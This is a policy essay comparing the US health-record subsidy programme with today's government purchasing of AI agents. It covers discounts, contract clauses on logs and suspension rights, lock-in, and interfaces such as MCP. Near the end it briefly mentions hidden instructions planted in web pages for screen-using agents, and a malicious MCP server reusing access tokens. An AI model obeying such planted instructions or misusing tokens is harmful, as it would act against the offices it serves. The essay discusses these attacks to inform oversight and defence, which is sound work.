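The tests took place before anyone installed the software. The programme also required testing in real use, but evaluations after installation "were never effective", according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, a study of drug-safety software in hospitals. This was a serious gap, because hospitals configure the same product in different ways. Certification required a function for ordering medicines, yet in a 2016 simulation by the Leapfrog Group, a patient-safety organisation, hospitals' ordering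 systems failed to flag 39% of potentially harmful orders, according to *Death By 1,000 Clicks*, a 2019 investigation by KFF Health News and *Fortune* magazine. An AI agent could pass a similar test with a clerk approving every letter, then be used in an office that had switched off the approval step.

### What users had to declare

Besides having certified software, doctors and hospitals had to show "meaningful use" of it, a standard the government planned to raise in stages. Stage 1 concentrated on capturing and sharing patient data and had 15 core objectives and a menu of 10 more, according to *Meaningful Use of Electronic Health Records*. One objective was to record whether each patient smoked. The government based the Stage 1 criteria on capabilities that were "currently available", HMP Global Learning Network reported. According to *Payment Reform*, a review for cancer specialists,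 Stage 2 put more emphasis on coordinating care and exchanging information, and Stage 3, which officials then expected in 2016, was supposed to show that care had improved.

Users attested that they had met the objectives by declaring it on a CMS or state website. Some declarations were wrong. According to KFF Health News, the health department's inspector general estimated in 2017 that Medicare had paid more than $729 million to hospitals and doctors who hadn't earned it.

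An accurate declaration could also mean little. One requirement was to send secure emails, and the government counted them. Halamka and Tripathi report that many organisations set up "dead letter boxes" to receive these emails, which satisfied the rule whether or not any clinician read them. The same could easily happen with oversight of AI agents if a payer counted their logs without checking whether anyone had used one to find an error.

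The timing of the payments also weakened the incentive to meet the harder requirements. ONC and CMS put Stage 2 off until 2014, while the bonuses shrank every year. A hospital that started in 2011 had collected 90% of its Medicare bonuses before Stage 2 began, and one that started in 2012 had collected 70%. For doctors who received the maximum, the figures were 86% and 68%. By the time the government asked early adopters for more, it had therefore already paid most of their bonuses and had to rely increasingly on penalties. Fierce Healthcare reported that an evaluation by Mathematica Policy Research found the programme had trouble moving beyond the "low bar" of Stage 1, partly because users were unhappy with how the software fitted their work.

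### What the deadlines favoured

After the final standards came out in July 2010, suppliers had a little over two years to get doctors started in time for the full bonus, and about three years for hospitals. In that time they had to pass the tests, sell the product, install it and train the staff. This would have been much harder for a company with only a promising new design than for one that could add the missing functions to a product already on the market. Halamka, who served on the federal standards committees under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama, told KFF Health News that 18 months was too short to get from a regulation to a highly usable product in doctors' hands.

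Suppliers describe the period in similar terms. Glen Tullman, who ran the EHR company Allscripts until 2012, said companies saw a one-time chance to gain market share and planned to "go back and fix it" afterwards. Rusty Frantz, who took over the rival NextGen in 2015, said his company had installed software "in a way that supported stimulus" rather than care. Both companies had faced lawsuits from unhappy customers, so their leaders had some reason to blame the government's timetable. But Tullman's account is more credible than a simple complaint about regulation because he was admitting to a choice his industry had made.

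*Financialization through Health IT, Part I* (Batt and Appelbaum, 2025) argues that the "rush to adopt" favoured established suppliers, and that the law set no penalty for systems that couldn't exchange data. Sales at Epic, already a leading supplier to large hospitals, rose by 27% in 2010 and 45% in 2011. But Epic might also have grown quickly under a slower programme, and the paper has no such programme for comparison.

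Other evidence suggests the market stayed open to newcomers, at least at first. About 65% of the suppliers on ONC's early list had 50 employees or fewer. Lite, Gordon and Stern (2020), in *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*, studied venture capital before and after the law. Investment grew at 13.0% in health-IT companies and 11.4% in EHR-related companies, compared with 6.9% for venture capital as a whole, according to the figures Batt and Appelbaum quote. Investors evidently didn't think the incumbents had already won. But being listed or funded didn't guarantee a company any sales, and hospitals with a deadline had good reason to buy from a company that had done the job before.

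The rules influenced what suppliers built as well as whose products sold. Halamka and Tripathi argue that certification left suppliers little programming capacity for improvements that users wanted. They would have limited certification to an interoperability test, in which each product had to read and write medical records on a public server. They also credit the programme with spreading common vocabularies for diagnoses, laboratory tests and drugs. Those vocabularies make records easier to compare between systems, so some of what the subsidy helped to entrench was useful.

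### The case for adoption first

David Blumenthal, who headed ONC while it wrote the first rules, gave KFF Health News the best-known explanation for why adoption came before interoperability: "They had to operate before they could interoperate." He said about 90% of providers had no system and no data to exchange, so demanding interoperability at the start seemed unrealistic. That was a fair, if somewhat exaggerated, description of doctors' offices. But he was repeating the misleading 9% baseline for hospitals, many of which already had some system to connect.

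While Blumenthal was in office, however, Health Imaging's *Blumenthal: Data exchange barriers need to disappear* reported him as saying that HITECH focused on interoperability and that the government couldn't support arrangements that restricted the exchange of records needed for care. He also knew that other countries had struggled with exchange, and told Fierce Healthcare that Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden had for years focused almost exclusively on adoption. He later admitted that he had failed to foresee how strongly business interests would work against sharing. Hospitals feared losing patients to competitors, and he compared asking them for their data to asking Amazon to share its data with Walmart.

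Other officials defend putting adoption first. Vindell Washington, who led ONC later, told Healthcare Dive that interoperability wasn't really possible until adoption had reached a tipping point. ONC's 2015 *Report to Congress* calls broad adoption "a prerequisite" for exchange. In a joint article that the Commonwealth Fund summarises, Blumenthal, Washington and two other former heads of the office cite a review of 500 studies, 84% of which concluded that health IT had improved the quality, safety or efficiency of care. The review is a good argument for electronic records, but it doesn't show that adoption had to come before interoperability.

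Two hospitals can't exchange electronic records if one of them keeps its records on paper, as the defence says, but the government could still have made a common interface a condition of payment and left it unused until others were ready. Farzad Mostashari, who joined ONC in 2009 and later led it, gives a stronger reply. He told KFF Health News that a useful, interoperable national system was "utterly infeasible" in the time available, because the need to stimulate the economy meant getting providers to adopt quickly. If so, the obstacle was the timetable, which Congress chose for reasons unrelated to medicine. Washington concedes part of this point in Health Data Management's *Former ONC leaders cite challenges in maximizing EHR benefits*, saying the law sped up adoption without leaving time to fix the shortcomings.

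The "operate first" argument is also limited to features that need a partner. It may justify delaying a common protocol between AI agents, but it is a weak reason to delay logs and stop commands, which a single office can use by itself.

### How much sooner hospitals adopted

If the payments caused lock-in by hurrying hospitals, it matters how much they sped up adoption. Adler-Milstein and Jha compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones from 2008 to 2015, with 2008–2010 as the period before the incentives, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. Their figures suggest that the payments added roughly eight percentage points a year, so without the money, adoption among eligible hospitals would have risen about 6.4 points a year instead of 14.2.

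Those rates imply a delay of about six years. Starting from 16% in 2010, adoption would reach 87% in 2015 if it rose 14.2 points a year, and in 2021 if it rose 6.4 points a year. The six-year estimate is rough, because adoption rarely follows a straight line, and probably too long, because the comparison tends to overstate the subsidy's effect.

Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2015) found a much smaller effect in *Investment subsidies and the adoption of electronic medical records in hospitals*. Adoption among the independent hospitals they studied grew from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. They estimated that without the incentives it would have reached 67% in 2011 and 77% by 2013, which would mean the money brought adoption forward by only two years. The estimate also implies that about seven in eight of the hospitals with a system in 2011 would have had one anyway. These hospitals could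 still claim the bonuses, which rewarded the use of certified software regardless of why the hospital had bought its system.

The two results conflict less than they seem. Dranove and colleagues' starting figure of 48% is far above the official 9%, so they were evidently counting less complete systems. Their data also stop in the first year of payments. Adler-Milstein and Jha used a stricter definition and followed hospitals for four more years. The subsidy may have done little to persuade hospitals to buy a first system, but much more to get them to complete it.

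If hospitals would have adopted about two years later without the subsidy, the claim that it caused lock-in is weak for them. Most would have chosen from nearly the same products in 2013 as in 2011. Halamka and Tripathi still described FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records using modern internet conventions, as "emerging" in 2017, so a hospital buying in 2013 could hardly have insisted on it. The claim is more plausible if the delay would have been six years, because many hospitals would have been choosing in the late 2010s, when they could have asked for FHIR from the start. Neither study can settle this, because both count how many hospitals had systems, not which suppliers or interfaces they chose. The adoption dates also don't capture the improvements that suppliers put aside to pass certification.

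A slower programme might also have delayed FHIR, the better alternative. Companies had more reason to develop a standard for exchanging electronic records once nearly every hospital kept them. If FHIR depended on that demand, hospitals could have waited much longer than six years for it.

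## What now pays for AI agents, and on what conditions

The United States has no bonus scheme for adopting AI agents like the one it ran for electronic health records. In federal agencies, the push to adopt AI comes mostly from AI companies selling far below their usual prices and from a White House that wants agencies to buy.

The source of an incentive to adopt AI determines who can attach conditions to it. A government that pays hospitals to adopt software can withhold the money until they do what it asks. When a supplier offers a discount, the supplier bears the cost and the government can only bargain over the terms. A target comes with no money to withhold, although an official who misses it may face consequences.

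Targets and similar pressure to adopt AI are common. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to assess their progress in adopting AI, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 went further. In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, criticizes the strategy for treating governance processes as obstacles to remove and for ranking the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment". China has set targets for its whole economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for an adoption rate above 70% for AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and an agent counts towards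 such targets whether or not anyone can inspect what it does.

### From a dollar per agency to half price

The main American discounts come through OneGov, a programme through which the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates software deals for all agencies at once. In August 2025, GSA announced that an agency could get a year of either Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. A few days later, Google offered Gemini for $0.47 (Bell, 2025, *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*). Anthropic's offer covered Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. GSA said it also included technical support to help agencies build Claude into their work quickly.

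The ChatGPT and Claude deals have since given way to discounts on tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list whose initials stand for "super intelligence", had these offers on 25 November 2026:

| Supplier | Price | Until | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local and tribal governments |
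| Anthropic | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local and tribal governments |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |

(Anthropic is on the list even though the Pentagon removed its models in 2026.)

When GSA announced the new OpenAI deal, it estimated the savings from OneGov's AI agreements at about $1.4 billion and said roughly 3.5 million federal employees had access. The savings come to about $400 per employee, or about $30 a month since the first deals. By comparison, the health-record programme paid the average participating clinician about $31,000.

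The $400 is probably not money that the Treasury would otherwise have spent. It seems to measure the discount from usual prices, and few agencies would have bought a licence for every employee at full price. Having access to a tool also doesn't mean using it. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) cites an OpenAI spokesperson who said the company had over a million users across federal, state and local government. It also reports that agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026. If each order cost a dollar, the suppliers had collected little more than $120 in total.

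The switch to token discounts changes what the subsidy encourages. Under the first deals, an agency paid one dollar whether ten people used the tool or ten thousand. Now each use of ChatGPT or Claude costs something, and the discount is worth most to the heaviest users. These are likely to include agencies running AI agents, since an agent reads and writes text at every step of a task. Half price may not strictly be a subsidy, because a company can charge half its list price and still cover its costs, which it can't do at a dollar per agency.

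An agency might run an agent that uses $200,000 worth of OpenAI tokens a year at list price. It pays $100,000 a year until December 2028, when its bill doubles unless OpenAI offers a new deal. Switching to a rival that charges half OpenAI's list price would then save it $100,000 a year. But if rebuilding connections, retraining staff and getting security approval for the new agent cost $150,000, the agency would need eighteen months to recover that money. A manager who has to balance this year's budget may well stay with OpenAI.

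Several suppliers have made similar offers, so OneGov resembles the category-wide subsidy discussed earlier, which speeds up adoption without choosing a winner. But it favours companies that can afford to give a product away for a year. Ask Sage, which sells its own AI platform, challenged the first dollar deals before the Government Accountability Office, which rules on disputes over federal contracts. According to Bell, Ask Sage's complaints included unclear prices for later years and missing security authorisations.

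### The loss-leader objection

Tillipman has made the most detailed case against the nominal prices. In a March 2026 paper, she compares them to loss leaders, goods that shops sell at a loss to bring customers in. Federal purchasing rules call it "buying in" when a supplier bids below cost in the hope of recovering the loss through later contracts.

FedScoop quotes her conclusion that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." She argues that a one-dollar price makes the purchase look almost free of risk, so agencies adopt the tool before they know what it will cost over its lifetime. During the cheap year, staff build it into their routines and the agency may lose some of its ability to do the work without it. By renewal, the supplier knows the agency can no longer credibly threaten to leave, so any exit rights the agency didn't get at the start are hard to get.

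She proposes that suppliers commit in advance to a price for after the promotion, that agencies run structured pilots with limits and track how dependent they have become, and that GSA make public disclosure of the full terms a condition of taking part in OneGov.

In August 2026, with the first three deals due to end on 30 September, agencies had little information about renewal prices. FedScoop reported that Google's reseller told customers they "must renew at a per user price" without publishing one, that OpenAI's listing mentioned tiers based on the number of users, and that Anthropic's gave no indication of future prices. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). This is only partial evidence, but it fits Tillipman's complaint about hidden terms.

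The outcome was milder than she feared. OpenAI's new deal has no access fee, minimum order or spending commitment, and Google's price did not change. Smeltzer also said that some agencies had used the OneGov deals to negotiate their own contracts, which suggests that at least a few buyers gained bargaining power from them. With five AI companies on GSA's list, none can easily charge an agency much more than a rival would.

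But a year gives agencies little time to become dependent, whereas by January 2029 some will have been building on these tools for more than three years. The new deals also only partly meet Tillipman's first demand. They fix a discount for more than two years but leave open what happens afterwards, and even with 50% off, a buyer will pay more if the list price rises.

### Assistants for staff and agents that act

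At first, these deals mostly provided assistants. An employee asks the assistant a question or has it draft a document, then decides what to do with the answer. Leaving such a tool mostly disrupts habits and saved work. Tillipman doubts that the OneGov deals create much traditional technical lock-in, but she thinks behavioural lock-in already exists, and told a webinar that she would "weep" if she had to destroy the Claude account holding her projects. Still, staff can learn a competing assistant fairly quickly, and no tenant's rent depends on which assistant staff use.

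An agent that opens case files and sends letters becomes harder to replace as other systems come to depend on it. The discounts cover agents too. According to GSA's announcement, Google's 2025 offer included ready-made agents for research and generating ideas, and let federal workers create their own. An agency could easily end up with hundreds of small agents built by employees who needed to finish a task and didn't think about logs. Because the offer costs $0.47 for the whole agency, budget officers would have little reason to ask how many agents there are.

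GSA's totals don't separate the use of assistants from the use of agents. The figure of 3.5 million employees with access is therefore a poor guide to how many agents now act on the government's behalf. The evidence of dependence collected so far is also mainly about assistants.

### What the government's buying rules require

OMB's second memorandum of April 2025, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025), warns agencies that buy AI against "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". Where applicable, contracts must include protections against lock-in, such as portable data and models, rights to code that the supplier produces under the contract, and transparent licensing and pricing. They must also let the agency test the system regularly, for instance every three or six months, using data that the supplier can't see.

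Other useful protections are optional. Vought encourages agencies to require that a supplier return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly, and asks them, "where practicable", to set criteria for retiring a system. The memorandum encourages documentation but does not explicitly require a log of what a system did.

The rules are stricter for "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people, including decisions about access to housing. A federal agency that let an AI agent decide on rent support would have to complete an impact assessment. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so a city housing office wouldn't have to complete one, even though cities can now buy ChatGPT and Claude at the federal discount.

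M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memorandum, and to renewals after that date. GSA announced the first dollar deals in August and described them as supporting the memorandum, but they seem to have come too early for its contract terms to be mandatory.

GSA then drafted its own standard contract clause, and the versions differ considerably in how much they would help an overseer. The first full draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), circulated in March and required suppliers to give the government a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". An agent had to summarise its intermediate steps and decision points, explain which model handled each request and why, and link to the material it had used, with excerpts. In the housing example, a clerk could have opened this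 record and found last year's income in it. However, the AI system would write the summary itself, and a summary can leave out the step that went wrong.

GSA revised the clause in June after industry objected. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares the two drafts and describes a new requirement for audit logs that track processing "without capturing or displaying actual government data". The purpose is to keep suppliers' employees from reading government files, which is reasonable. But such a log would record that the agent consulted the payroll register at 10:14 and omit the figure it got back. To find the error, the housing office would need a second log, under its own control, that kept the contents.

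Neither Letson and colleagues nor Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the step-by-step summary among the June draft's provisions, so it is unclear how much of that duty survived. Both report a new exemption for trade secrets, source code and model weights. A supplier could plausibly argue that its hidden instructions to an agent are also trade secrets, which would make it harder for the office to learn why the agent acted as it did.

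GSA issued the final text of its AI contract clause at the end of September. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause expressly covers "agentic" systems, along with chatbots and document tools in which a language model is a material feature. Including those document tools closes a possible loophole, because M-25-22 exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, and suppliers could deliver an agent as a feature of office software.

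The final clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed this only until the supplier had dealt with performance problems, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). This gives the government a legal right to stop using an agent, but whether a clerk can halt one in the middle of a task depends on the software.

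Suppliers must also report, within seven days, any change that materially weakens a model's safeguards or the accuracy of its answers. In the March draft, the seven days ran from when the supplier identified the problem, so an agent could make worse decisions for some time before anyone told the office. That draft also called for suppliers to make a reasonable effort, before replacing a model, to offer the new one alongside it for a trial period (30 days for a major version). The June draft kept the trial period and required 30 days' notice of the replacement. During the trial, the housing office could run last month's applications through both models and compare the decisions.

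The terms for leaving a supplier are the most developed. The March draft required suppliers to provide tools for exporting all the government's data in open formats, complete enough for another system to reconstruct the data. It also required open formats and interfaces for custom configurations and workflows, which matter more for an agent than old conversations do. The June draft kept the export requirement. Both drafts also required suppliers to delete the government's data when a contract ends, so an office that forgot to export its logs first would lose them.

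It is not entirely clear from the final clause which logs an office could take with it. Wiley reports that the clause's definition of the government's data excludes "technical system-level generated information", which may or may not cover an agent's record of the commands it sent to other programs. The clause also limits what a supplier owes if the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failings. For a $400,000 order, the supplier would pay at most $100,000 towards the cost of taking the system out of service, and the agency would have to pay the rest.

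Tillipman agrees with GSA that the government needs exit rights. She thinks an agency should be able to recreate its essential data, relationships and workflows with a different provider, which is a demanding standard. But she thought the March draft went too far by banning any technology that makes a customer dependent on its supplier, because that dictates how companies build their products. She also expected the clause to hurt smaller suppliers most. A small company selling a tool built on Claude would have been responsible for Anthropic's compliance without a practical way to check it. Health-record certification may have favoured established companies in the same way.

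Another obstacle is that the government mostly buys AI through a fast route for commercial products. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, this route limits an agency's power to demand more than other customers get. Tillipman (2026), writing about the Pentagon's AI contracts, considers the failure to secure transparency and audit rights through such routes more consequential than the public dispute over what the models may be used for. GSA's clause, which overrides a supplier's conflicting terms of service, is an attempt to get around this limit. But GSA adopted the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations and can withdraw it unless a formal rule follows.

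Public reaction has focused on other matters. The critics in Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026) mostly discuss political bias in models and the protection of government data. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, called the final text a significant improvement, while the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said parts of it could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

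The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, fourteen months after the first dollar deals. In the health-record programme, by contrast, the government published its standards before it paid any bonuses. GSA may still end up with more influence over its suppliers than the health department had, because the first AI deals lasted only about a year. That gave GSA an early chance to renegotiate, and OpenAI's new agreement includes GSA's AI terms. The health department had already paid early adopters most of their bonuses when its stricter requirements began. The clause won't automatically apply to contracts that agencies have negotiated outside GSA, and each contracting officer decides whether to add it to existing contracts.

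### Health care considers paying again

The department that ran the health-record programme has asked the public what it should do to "accelerate the adoption and use of AI as part of clinical care", and had received nearly 500 replies by 23 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *HHS Asks the Public* (2026). ONC, the office that certified health records, is one of the two bodies behind the request. The department asked about regulation, research funding and changes to what public insurance pays for, and whether grants, prizes, certification or testing would help most.

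No subsidy has resulted from this so far, so the department can still set conditions before it pays anyone. Many replies described problems familiar from the health-record years. Respondents complained that data doesn't move well between institutions and that nobody knows who is accountable for a clinical AI system once it is in use. Several asked for clearer federal guidance on monitoring these systems after installation, the stage at which health-record testing had failed.

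Stempniak reports in *Feds should take page from EHRs* that two radiologists, Richard Heller and Nina Kottler, have proposed a "meaningful use" scheme for AI. It would directly copy the earlier programme for electronic records, with payments that start high and decline. Both are executives at Radiology Partners, which would presumably qualify for the payments. They argue that AI, like electronic records, costs a lot at the start and benefits the whole health system later, and that the scheme could also ensure interoperability and promote responsible use.

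The economic argument is sound if patients and insurers get the benefits while the practice pays the bill. The payment schedule is weaker, because the payer would again spend most of the money before anyone knows what to ask for. A level schedule, or one that paid more in later years for evidence that someone had used the logs to find and fix errors, would give the payer more influence once it knew more, but would probably persuade fewer practices to start.

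### The case for moving quickly

When OMB published its two memoranda, Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said agencies faced "a widening gap in adopting AI" and blamed it largely on bureaucracy and outdated purchasing (White House (2025)). Delaying adoption makes public services slower and may also make oversight worse.

One reason is that some employees already use AI tools their organisation hasn't approved, as 27% of government professionals said they did in a Thomson Reuters survey cited by FedScoop. An agency has no contract covering those tools, no log of what staff typed into them and no way to switch them off. Even a badly designed official system is easier to supervise than a clerk's personal account, so some of the risk that seems to come from the OneGov deals may have existed already, and the deals may make it easier for managers to see.

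Agencies also become better buyers of AI agents by using them. An agency that has never run an agent will struggle to specify what the agent's log should contain, or to recognize when a supplier's explanation of an error makes no sense. Tillipman notes that most agencies lack the capacity to enforce the narrower, more precise contract terms she would prefer. They will probably need experience with AI to develop that capacity. Collingridge's dilemma also supports this view, since people learn which changes a technology needs largely by using it.

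Buying centrally and early also has advantages. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing service, argues that when agencies buy separately, they get different terms and lose bargaining power. One contract would also be easier to change than a hundred if a regulator wanted every AI agent in government to keep the same kind of log.

These are good reasons for many agencies to start soon, but weaker ones for giving a tool to 3.5 million people at once. An agency can learn what to put in a contract from a few dozen clerks and one well-chosen task, and can still easily change its mind afterwards. GSA itself advises buyers to begin with a small group of users and measure the results. But under a flat price per agency, a trial with thirty people costs as much as giving the tool to everyone. The token discounts are better here because a small trial costs less than a large rollout.

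## Interfaces: how systems connect, and who can look in

GSA's contract clause lets the government suspend an AI model, but an agency needs a working connection to the system to use this right. An auditor also needs one to check an agent's decisions, as does a rival supplier to take over the agent's work. In the health-record programme, suppliers and hospitals largely decided who could connect to a record system and at what price, and many had reasons to keep others out.

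### Why subsidised records stayed apart

For one hospital to use another's records, both systems have to represent medical information in compatible ways, staff have to use the same terms, and the software has to match each record to the right patient. Konnoth and Scheffler, in *Can Electronic Health Records Be Saved?*, describe problems with all three. Suppliers encoded the same information differently, medical specialties had their own vocabularies, and a request for the records of a John Smith born on a certain date could match several people in a large health system.

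Without a common interface, engineers have to build a separate translation for each pair of systems. Linking ten hospitals that use ten different products to one another takes 45 custom connections, while a shared standard would need only one per hospital. ONC's *Report on Health Information Blocking* (2015) describes customers' complaints about high prices for routine connections, such as those to local laboratories, and about further fees each time they sent, received or searched for a patient's record. Many also complained about the cost of extracting their own data and moving to another product.

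ONC concluded that differences in suppliers' costs did not fully explain the variation in prices. It thought some suppliers were probably exploiting customers who could not easily leave and had known little about the total cost when they bought. This resembles the pattern Farrell and Klemperer described, in which a supplier makes its money after the customer has committed. A fee per search also discourages checking, because an auditor with a fixed budget will look at fewer records.

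Konnoth and Scheffler think incentives may have been a bigger obstacle than technology. Like hospitals, which feared losing patients, suppliers had a reason to resist sharing, because customers can leave more easily when records are easy to move. This may partly explain the technical problems, since suppliers with more to gain from sharing might have built better ways to do it. Hospitals also overstated the legal barriers. Some acted as if federal privacy law always required a patient's permission to share records, although it explicitly allows sharing for treatment.

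The subsidy did little to change these incentives. HITECH called for records that could exchange information, but according to Konnoth and Scheffler, CMS and ONC left exchange out of the first stage of meaningful use and asked for too little of it later. The effects were still visible in 2022. *Primary Care Physicians' Satisfaction With Interoperable Health Information Technology* reports a survey of 2,088 family physicians from that year, in which 38% said that information from organisations with the same EHR was very easy to use, but only 8% said this of information from a different EHR. A doctor therefore has good reason to buy the EHR that the neighbouring hospital uses. This is the network effect in Arthur's model, and it benefits a particular supplier.

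### How common information blocking was

ONC's 2015 report says information blocking occurs when people or organisations "knowingly and unreasonably interfere with the exchange or use of electronic health information". Hospitals that merely implement a standard differently are not blocking, nor is one that withholds a record because privacy law requires it. Congress later banned the practice and set a stricter test for suppliers than for hospitals and doctors. A supplier breaks the rule if it should have known that its conduct would probably interfere, while a hospital or doctor has to know that the conduct is unreasonable.

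ONC describes an arrangement that testing the software before installation would have missed. The product could send secure messages to a large network of doctors, but the supplier and the hospital set it up so that users had to choose recipients from a list of members of the hospital's own network.

ONC received about 60 unsolicited complaints in 2014, which are weak evidence of how common the problem was. In *Information Blocking*, Adler-Milstein and Pfeifer (2017) surveyed leaders of health information exchanges, organisations that pass records between hospitals and doctors. Sixty people replied, a response rate of 57%. Half said suppliers routinely blocked information, most often by selling products with limited interoperability. A quarter said hospitals routinely did so, most often by pressing other providers to adopt a particular technology.

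Researchers have since repeated the survey of exchanges, and a separate survey has asked hospitals. The table combines figures from ONC's *Perceptions of Information Blocking in 2023* (2024) and ONC's *Trends in Hospital Leaders’ Perceptions of Information Blocking* (2026):

| Share reporting possible blocking (%) | 2015 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges: by suppliers, routinely | 50 | 29 | – | – | 30 | – |
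| Exchanges: by health systems, routinely | 25 | 19 | – | – | 13 | – |
| Hospitals: by suppliers, at least sometimes | – | – | 17 | 22 | 12 | 9 |
| Hospitals: by anyone, at least sometimes | – | – | 42 | 32 | 27 | 19 |

The samples of exchanges are small but cover much of the field. The 76 exchanges that answered in 2023 were about 80% of those known to exist. In the same year, 2,412 hospitals answered, roughly half of those eligible. Becker's Hospital Review's *Most EHR vendors still applying information blocking practices, study finds* reports that 42% of the 89 exchanges in the 2019 round complained of inappropriately high prices. By 2025, according to Healthcare Dive, 71% of exchanges had experienced some form of possible blocking, down from more than 90% in 2019. About a third of those that had experienced it from suppliers still called it routine.

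In 2023, 30% of exchanges said that suppliers routinely blocked information, compared with 2% of hospitals. One likely reason is that a hospital deals mainly with its own supplier, while an exchange deals with many. If one supplier in ten blocks information, a hospital with one supplier has a 10% chance of dealing with one that does, and an exchange that works with ten has a 65% chance of dealing with at least one. The exchanges' answers fit this explanation, since 56% said that few or no suppliers engaged in blocking. Exchanges may also compete with suppliers' own networks, which would give them a motive to complain.

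ONC's online portal received 856 possible claims of blocking between April 2021 and November 2023, 545 of them from patients. Of the 856, 719 were about hospitals, doctors and other care providers, and 118 were about suppliers of certified software. Few patients deal with software suppliers. Hospitals do, but 97% of those that had experienced blocking said in the 2023 survey that they rarely or never reported it to the health department.

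These surveys make it hard to accept Halamka and Tripathi's view that information blocking was a myth, although the surveys record perceptions rather than legal findings. They can't show that the subsidy caused the blocking, because nobody ran a comparable survey before the payments began. But blocking continued after nearly every hospital had certified software, so certification was evidently not enough to open the interfaces.

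### Three ways for an agent to reach a tool

If the housing office's agent needs a tenant's income from the payroll register, it could get the figure through a shared protocol, through a supplier's own connector, or by operating the register's screens as a clerk would.

The best-known shared protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. A program called an MCP server stands between the agent and the register. The exchange goes like this:

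1. The agent's software asks the server which tools it offers, and receives a name, a description and a list of required inputs for each.
2. The software gives these descriptions to the model along with the tenant's message.
3. The model writes a request to use the income lookup, with the tenant's number and the year.
4. The software puts the request into a standard message and sends it to the server.
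5. The server queries the register and returns the figure, which the software passes to the model.

The office can set the agent's software to hold each request until a clerk approves it. It can also install a gateway, a program through which all messages between agents and servers must pass. The gateway could record that the agent asked for last year's income, block that request, limit the number of lookups or cut the agent off. Because the messages have a common form, one gateway can cover agents from several suppliers. But it captures only requests and replies, so its records don't show why the model chose the wrong year, and it misses anything the agent does by another route.

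Suppose the company that sold the office its case-file system also sells the agent, and links the two privately. The model writes much the same request, but the supplier's software carries it out on the supplier's servers, in a format the supplier needn't publish. The supplier can observe and stop every step, while the office can only use the controls the supplier provides or cancel the agent's access altogether. If the connector also reaches a payroll register that the office runs itself, the office can at least check and limit the requests that arrive there. Some EHR suppliers reportedly put their customers in a similar position by making them use the supplier's own messaging service, even when other certified services were available.

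An agent that operates a screen doesn't need a software interface to the register. Its software takes a screenshot, the model decides where to click or what to type, and the software does it and takes another screenshot. The office can save the screenshots and clicks, close the window or disable the account. But in the register's own records, the agent looks like the clerk whose account it uses. It is also hard to limit precisely what the agent can do, because a click in the same place may open a file on one page and send a letter on another. Chan and colleagues think it is probably infeasible to link individual mouse clicks to agents, and ask whether linking groups of actions would work better. They also warn that attackers can give an agent hidden instructions by changing a web page in ways people wouldn't notice.

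An important advantage of operating a screen, though, is that it can work even if a supplier refuses to offer an interface or charges a great deal for one. A customer who wanted to leave could have an agent copy its records out page by page, if the contract allowed it. As agents get better at using screens, customers may become harder to lock in, but overseers may also have more trouble telling what agents have done.

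Chan and colleagues would prefer agents to use separate "agent channels", and they give MCP as an early example. A service could then shut out agents in an emergency without cutting off people. Services could attract agents by making these channels faster or less restricted than the pages for people. Chan and colleagues considered this urgent in 2025 because agents still struggled with human pages and would need a separate channel less once they improved.

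### What MCP left out, and what came later

MCP's first version had no rules for authorisation, meaning who may use a server and for what. That was understandable while most servers ran on the user's own computer, but it became a serious gap once companies offered servers over the internet. The project added authorisation in March 2025 using OAuth, a common method that lets a person allow one program to act for them in another without giving it their password. Instead, the program receives a token, which it presents with each request.

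This left a weakness that the project addressed in June 2025. If several servers accept the same token, a malicious server that receives it can use it at the others. A translation tool, for example, might use the agent's token to open the payroll register. The agent's software must now name the intended server when it asks for a token. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) change list, this is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining tokens. In 2026, the Model Context Protocol blog announced a stable extension that lets an organisation manage access to servers centrally, through the system that already handles its staff logins.

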